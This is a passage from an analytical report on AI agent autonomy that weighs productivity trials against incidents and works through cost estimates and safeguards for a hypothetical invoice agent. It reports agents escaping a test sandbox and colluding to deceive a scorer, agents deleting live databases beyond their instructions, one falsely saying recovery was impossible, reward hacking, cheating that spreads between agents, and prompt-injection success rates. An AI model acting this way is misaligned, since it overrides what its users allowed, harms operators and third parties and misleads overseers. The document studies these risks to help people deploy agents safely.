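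It is also unclear which agents the argument covers. The table of levels requires only that a model create and run new code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely. The text adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a sealed test environment. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion but define full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives, without responsible human oversight. The invoice agent neither creates and runs new code nor develops its own objectives, so it could pay $1,200 without approval under both papers' rules.

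### Confined agents and unhelpful supervisors

The main reply to this argument is that Feng and colleagues allow exceptions for closed environments and for work that people would make worse by intervening.

Confining an agent is a good way to limit harm, as long as the confinement holds. Suppose an agent spends a weekend looking for a faster sorting program on a computer with no network connection. It writes and runs thousands of programs without approval, and a person tests the best one on Monday. The worst likely outcome is that the search finds nothing useful and wastes electricity, while requiring approval for each attempt would remove the benefit of letting the agent work unattended.

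But somebody has to check that the confinement works. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. An assessor who went by the agents' intended environment would have rated their action space as very small.

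There is less evidence that people make results worse. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, which shows that their approval added little protection, not that it did damage. Intervention can do damage, though. Stopping an agent partway through moving a database, for example, can leave half the records in each place. That risk is a reason to choose safe stopping points in advance, but it doesn't apply to a payment, which a clerk can hold.

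These exceptions are closer to Mitchell and colleagues' position than the title of their paper suggests. In both, a person still sets the boundary and can stop the work, so the disagreement is mostly about how often a person needs to be involved while the work is under way.

### Controlled trials with programmers

The best controlled evidence on productivity comes from programming. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects and randomly assigned 246 of their own tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much since.

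METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

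A negative figure means AI saved time. Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The second trial probably underestimates the savings, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR made this problem worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person 20 hours.

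Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours unaided. AI cuts the time by 4% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. The total saving is about 21 of the 100 hours, but if those two tasks are missing from the trial, the measured saving will be 4%.

Parallel work is also hard to time, because a developer who starts an agent and turns to something else can't easily say how long the first task took. METR thinks developers were probably working faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials, and trials that assign each developer, instead of each task, to the AI or no-AI group.

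Surveys give larger numbers. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff reported the smallest changes of any group, possibly because they knew people had overestimated these gains before. An early look at public output suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

Measuring output instead of asking people can overstate the time saved. The research group Epoch AI used language models to judge how long engineers would have needed to produce the same code without Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. If a programmer uses an agent to add a feature that would have taken two days by hand, but that nobody would have spent two days on, the gain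 is worth less than two days of work.

### From faster tasks to company profits

Savings on tasks have not shown up in most companies' profits. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organization's operating profit to it, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant.

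These figures are shares of respondents, so the 37% is only an approximate share of firms, and the answers are opinions rather than audited accounts. The question also covered every use of AI, while only about two in ten respondents said their organizations were scaling up agents across the business. The other 63% may still have gained something, since some of them reported lower costs in particular departments, and 32% of all respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

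Part of the gap is probably due to accounting. If an agent saves each of ten clerks half an hour a day, the company saves five hours of work but still pays ten salaries. Profit rises only if the clerks use the time for other valuable work, or if the company hires fewer people as it grows. The agent also costs money to run, and about a fifth of respondents said operating costs were limiting their use of AI. A company therefore can't count savings on licences alone, like those Dayos reported, as profit.

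Agents may still work despite the flat 37%, since a company that reorganizes its billing around one may need a year or two before the savings appear. But a deployer should count a benefit only when it can name the cost that will fall or the extra work that will get done.

### Two deleted databases

Incident reports are the main public evidence of harm. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) records that Lemkin had also told the agent not to alter code without permission. The agent then told him he could not roll back the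 database, but he tried and recovered the data.

A more damaging deletion followed on 24 April 2026. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent deleted the live database and its backups with one request, in nine seconds.

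| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Needed permission for any change, but only according to its instructions | Had written rules against unrequested destructive commands, which nothing enforced |
| Action space | Could write to the live database while developing software | Could do anything the token allowed, far beyond the test environment |
| Reversibility | The owner restored the data, although the agent had said this was impossible | The backups were on the deleted volume; Railway later recovered the data |

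Both agents had more autonomy in practice than on paper. An assessor who relied on their instructions would have recorded that a person had to approve any destructive step, but no software enforced this. Osmond and Jego identified the same weakness in payment limits that exist only in an agent's instructions.

The PocketOS case also supports Mitchell and colleagues' decision to treat code-writing agents separately. They argue that developers can restrict agents at the first four levels by controlling the code they can reach, while an agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches its developers didn't foresee. The PocketOS agent had no tool for deleting storage volumes and wrote the request itself, so a list of its approved tools would have missed the most dangerous thing it could do. Anyone assessing a coding agent needs to search the machine for every password and token the agent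 could find.

Recovering the data did not undo all the harm. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had lost three months of bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

### Different models with the same permissions

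An accurate classification can still miss a large difference between two agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating, or "reward hacking", means satisfying an automatic check without properly doing the job. The tests use 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeat each variant five times. In one test, Faisal reports, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't mention it.

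| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although the scenarios were the same. If a company replaced one of these models with another inside the invoice agent, the agent's tools, payment limit and approval rule would stay the same. Its place on Singapore's grid, its levels on Safin and Balta's two scales and its score under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula would not change either, because none of these methods includes the model's behavior. The Forum's record handles the change better because it requires test results from the exact version in use.

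According to CyberScoop, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability and probably came from how its developer had trained it. Models also failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, so a company can't rely on an agent's own account of its work.

The rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent could cheat much less often when paying ordinary invoices. They are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. This imprecision can't explain the large gap between the top and bottom of the table, but the order of models with similar scores may be unreliable. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public tests itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest.

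Outsiders can still manipulate an agent that rarely cheats. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection with 15 attacks, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's newest models did better on this test than on cheating. A company choosing a model for an invoice agent that reads strangers' email should look at both results.

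### The invoice agent's monthly balance

Suppose a large company gives the agent 10,000 invoices a month, each for no more than $5,000. All of the figures are invented. The agent saves five minutes of a clerk's time on each invoice, worth $2.50 at $30 an hour:

10,000 × $2.50 = $25,000

It makes a costly mistake on 0.3% of invoices, and each mistake costs $500:

10,000 × 0.003 × $500 = $15,000

The company therefore gains $10,000 a month before the cost of running the agent. At an error rate of 0.5%, losses would reach $25,000 and the gain would disappear. Clerks make mistakes too, so the company should count only the agent's additional errors. If clerks would have caused $5,000 in losses on the same work, the gain from using the agent rises from $10,000 to $15,000.

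The company could ask clerks to review the 2,000 largest invoices for $1 each, or $2,000 a month. Suppose these invoices account for $12,000 of the $15,000 in losses. If c is the share of those losses that the clerks catch, the review pays for itself when:

$12,000 × c > $2,000, so c > 1/6, or about 17%

| Arrangement | Remaining losses | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $15,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
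| Largest 2,000, catching 13.6% of losses | $13,368 | $2,000 | $9,632 |
| Largest 2,000, catching 50% of losses | $9,000 | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| All 10,000, catching 50% of losses | $7,500 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

Clerks as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would cost more than they saved. Attentive clerks would be well worth the money, but only for the largest invoices. The other 8,000 invoices account for $3,000 of losses, so spending $8,000 to review them would lose money even if the clerks caught every error. The company could find out which row applies by planting errors in the clerks' queue and counting how many they catch.

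The savings are as uncertain as the losses. Saving five minutes 10,000 times a month frees about 833 hours, roughly the work of five full-time clerks. If the company cuts no jobs and only half of the freed time goes to useful work, the monthly benefit is $12,500 and the unreviewed agent produces a net loss of $2,500, even though every clerk may feel more productive.

The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Suppose 200 invoices a month have no matching order, and an agent that cheats would invent a match. At Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate, the agent would invent one or two matches a month, costing about $800, compared with about 126 at the highest rate, costing about $63,000. Nobody knows whether those rates apply to invoices, so the company needs its own test.

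### Fraud, shared failures and other people's losses

So far the losses are ordinary mistakes. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each month that an attacker gets 200 fraudulent payments of $5,000 past the agent:

0.01 × 200 × $5,000 = $10,000

This exactly cancels the net gain from using the agent without review. If the real chance is 0.1%, the agent still produces an average net gain of $9,000 a month, but if it is 5%, the agent produces an average net loss of $40,000 a month.

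The company cannot learn the right figure by waiting. Even after two years without such a fraud, the monthly chance of one could be as high as 11.7% at 95% confidence, which would mean an expected loss of about $117,000 a month. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take almost 25 years without one, and both the model and the attackers would change in that time.

Two public collections of incidents don't count the times an agent worked normally, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents fail. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from users, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. That share could rise just because people stopped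 reporting small problems. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions doesn't give a failure rate either, because it doesn't show how many of those actions were mistakes.

An average also doesn't show whether losses come steadily or all at once. A 1% chance each month of 200 fraudulent payments has the same expected cost as two independent fraudulent payments every month. A company that lost $10,000 every month would soon notice and fix the problem. A company exposed to the larger fraud would gain $10,000 in most months and then lose $1 million at once, which could bankrupt it. Over five years, the chance of at least one such loss is about 45%.

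Agents tend to fail together because they share models, instructions and software. If one forged invoice deceives an agent, 199 more like it probably will too. Adding a second agent to check the first helps less if both run on the same model. If each missed 10% of forgeries independently, together they would miss 1%, but if the same forgeries deceive both, they could still miss 10%.

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated as well. When the cheat was marked as rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs 50 invoice agents with a shared record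 of past work can't treat them as 50 independent risks. It should remove a bad example from the record instead of just labelling it.

The company's calculation leaves out losses that other people bear. Suppose each of the agent's 30 monthly mistakes also costs a supplier $400 in late bills and time on the phone. Suppliers lose $12,000 while the company gains $10,000, so the agent causes a combined loss of $2,000 even though it looks profitable to its owner. The car-rental businesses that used PocketOS had no say in how it ran its coding agent. Contracts and lawsuits may return some of these costs to the company, but usually later.

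A deployer can use Mitchell and colleagues' list to look for harms to privacy, equity or employment that aren't recorded as expenses. Some of these harms shouldn't be offset against savings in clerks' time at all. If an agent could expose a supplier's home address to someone dangerous, saving a few thousand dollars would not make that acceptable.

### Limits that work when the estimates are wrong

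A company that can't estimate a probability can still limit what happens if it has guessed badly. A cap is the simplest way. Suppose ordinary code stops automatic payments to recently added bank accounts once they reach $50,000 in a month, and sends the rest to a clerk. The large fraud would then end after ten payments:

| Monthly chance of the fraud | Net gain without a cap | Net gain with a $50,000 cap |
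|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9,000 | $9,950 |
| 1% | $0 | $9,500 |
| 5% | −$40,000 | $7,500 |
| 20% | −$190,000 | $0 |

The table leaves out the clerk's extra work. Without the cap, the agent produces a net gain only if the chance is below 1%. With the cap, it still produces a net gain at 5% and breaks even at 20%. The cap works only if the agent cannot change stored bank details. Otherwise, an attacker could replace a trusted supplier's account number, and the payments would not count as new. PocketOS lacked this kind of limit. A token that could manage only web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent did.

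Staged release limits how much a company loses while it is still learning, as in Utah's move from approval of every prescription to later sampling. Suppose the invoice agent's true error rate is 2% instead of the expected 0.3%. At full volume, it would make 200 mistakes in the first month, costing $100,000. With only 500 invoices, it would make about ten mistakes, costing $5,000, which is still far enough above the expected one or two mistakes to show that something is wrong. The first stage would probably reveal nothing about a rare attack, though. A new model should also start with a small share of invoices because its error rate may be different.

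Making actions reversible gives people time to correct the mistakes they notice. Until the PocketOS deletion, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to restore it, but the same deletion through its programming interface was immediate and irreversible. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that both routes now have the 48-hour delay. Because an agent may use a different route from a person, an assessor should check whether an action is reversible through the route the agent will take.

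Holding the invoice agent's payments in a batch for 48 hours would give clerks a similar delay, though some bills would be paid late. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or release the payments, and somebody has to check the queue, including at weekends. Delaying payments would not stop the agent from emailing a confidential price list to the wrong supplier. To guard against that, the company would have to hold outgoing emails as well, or deny the agent access to the price list.
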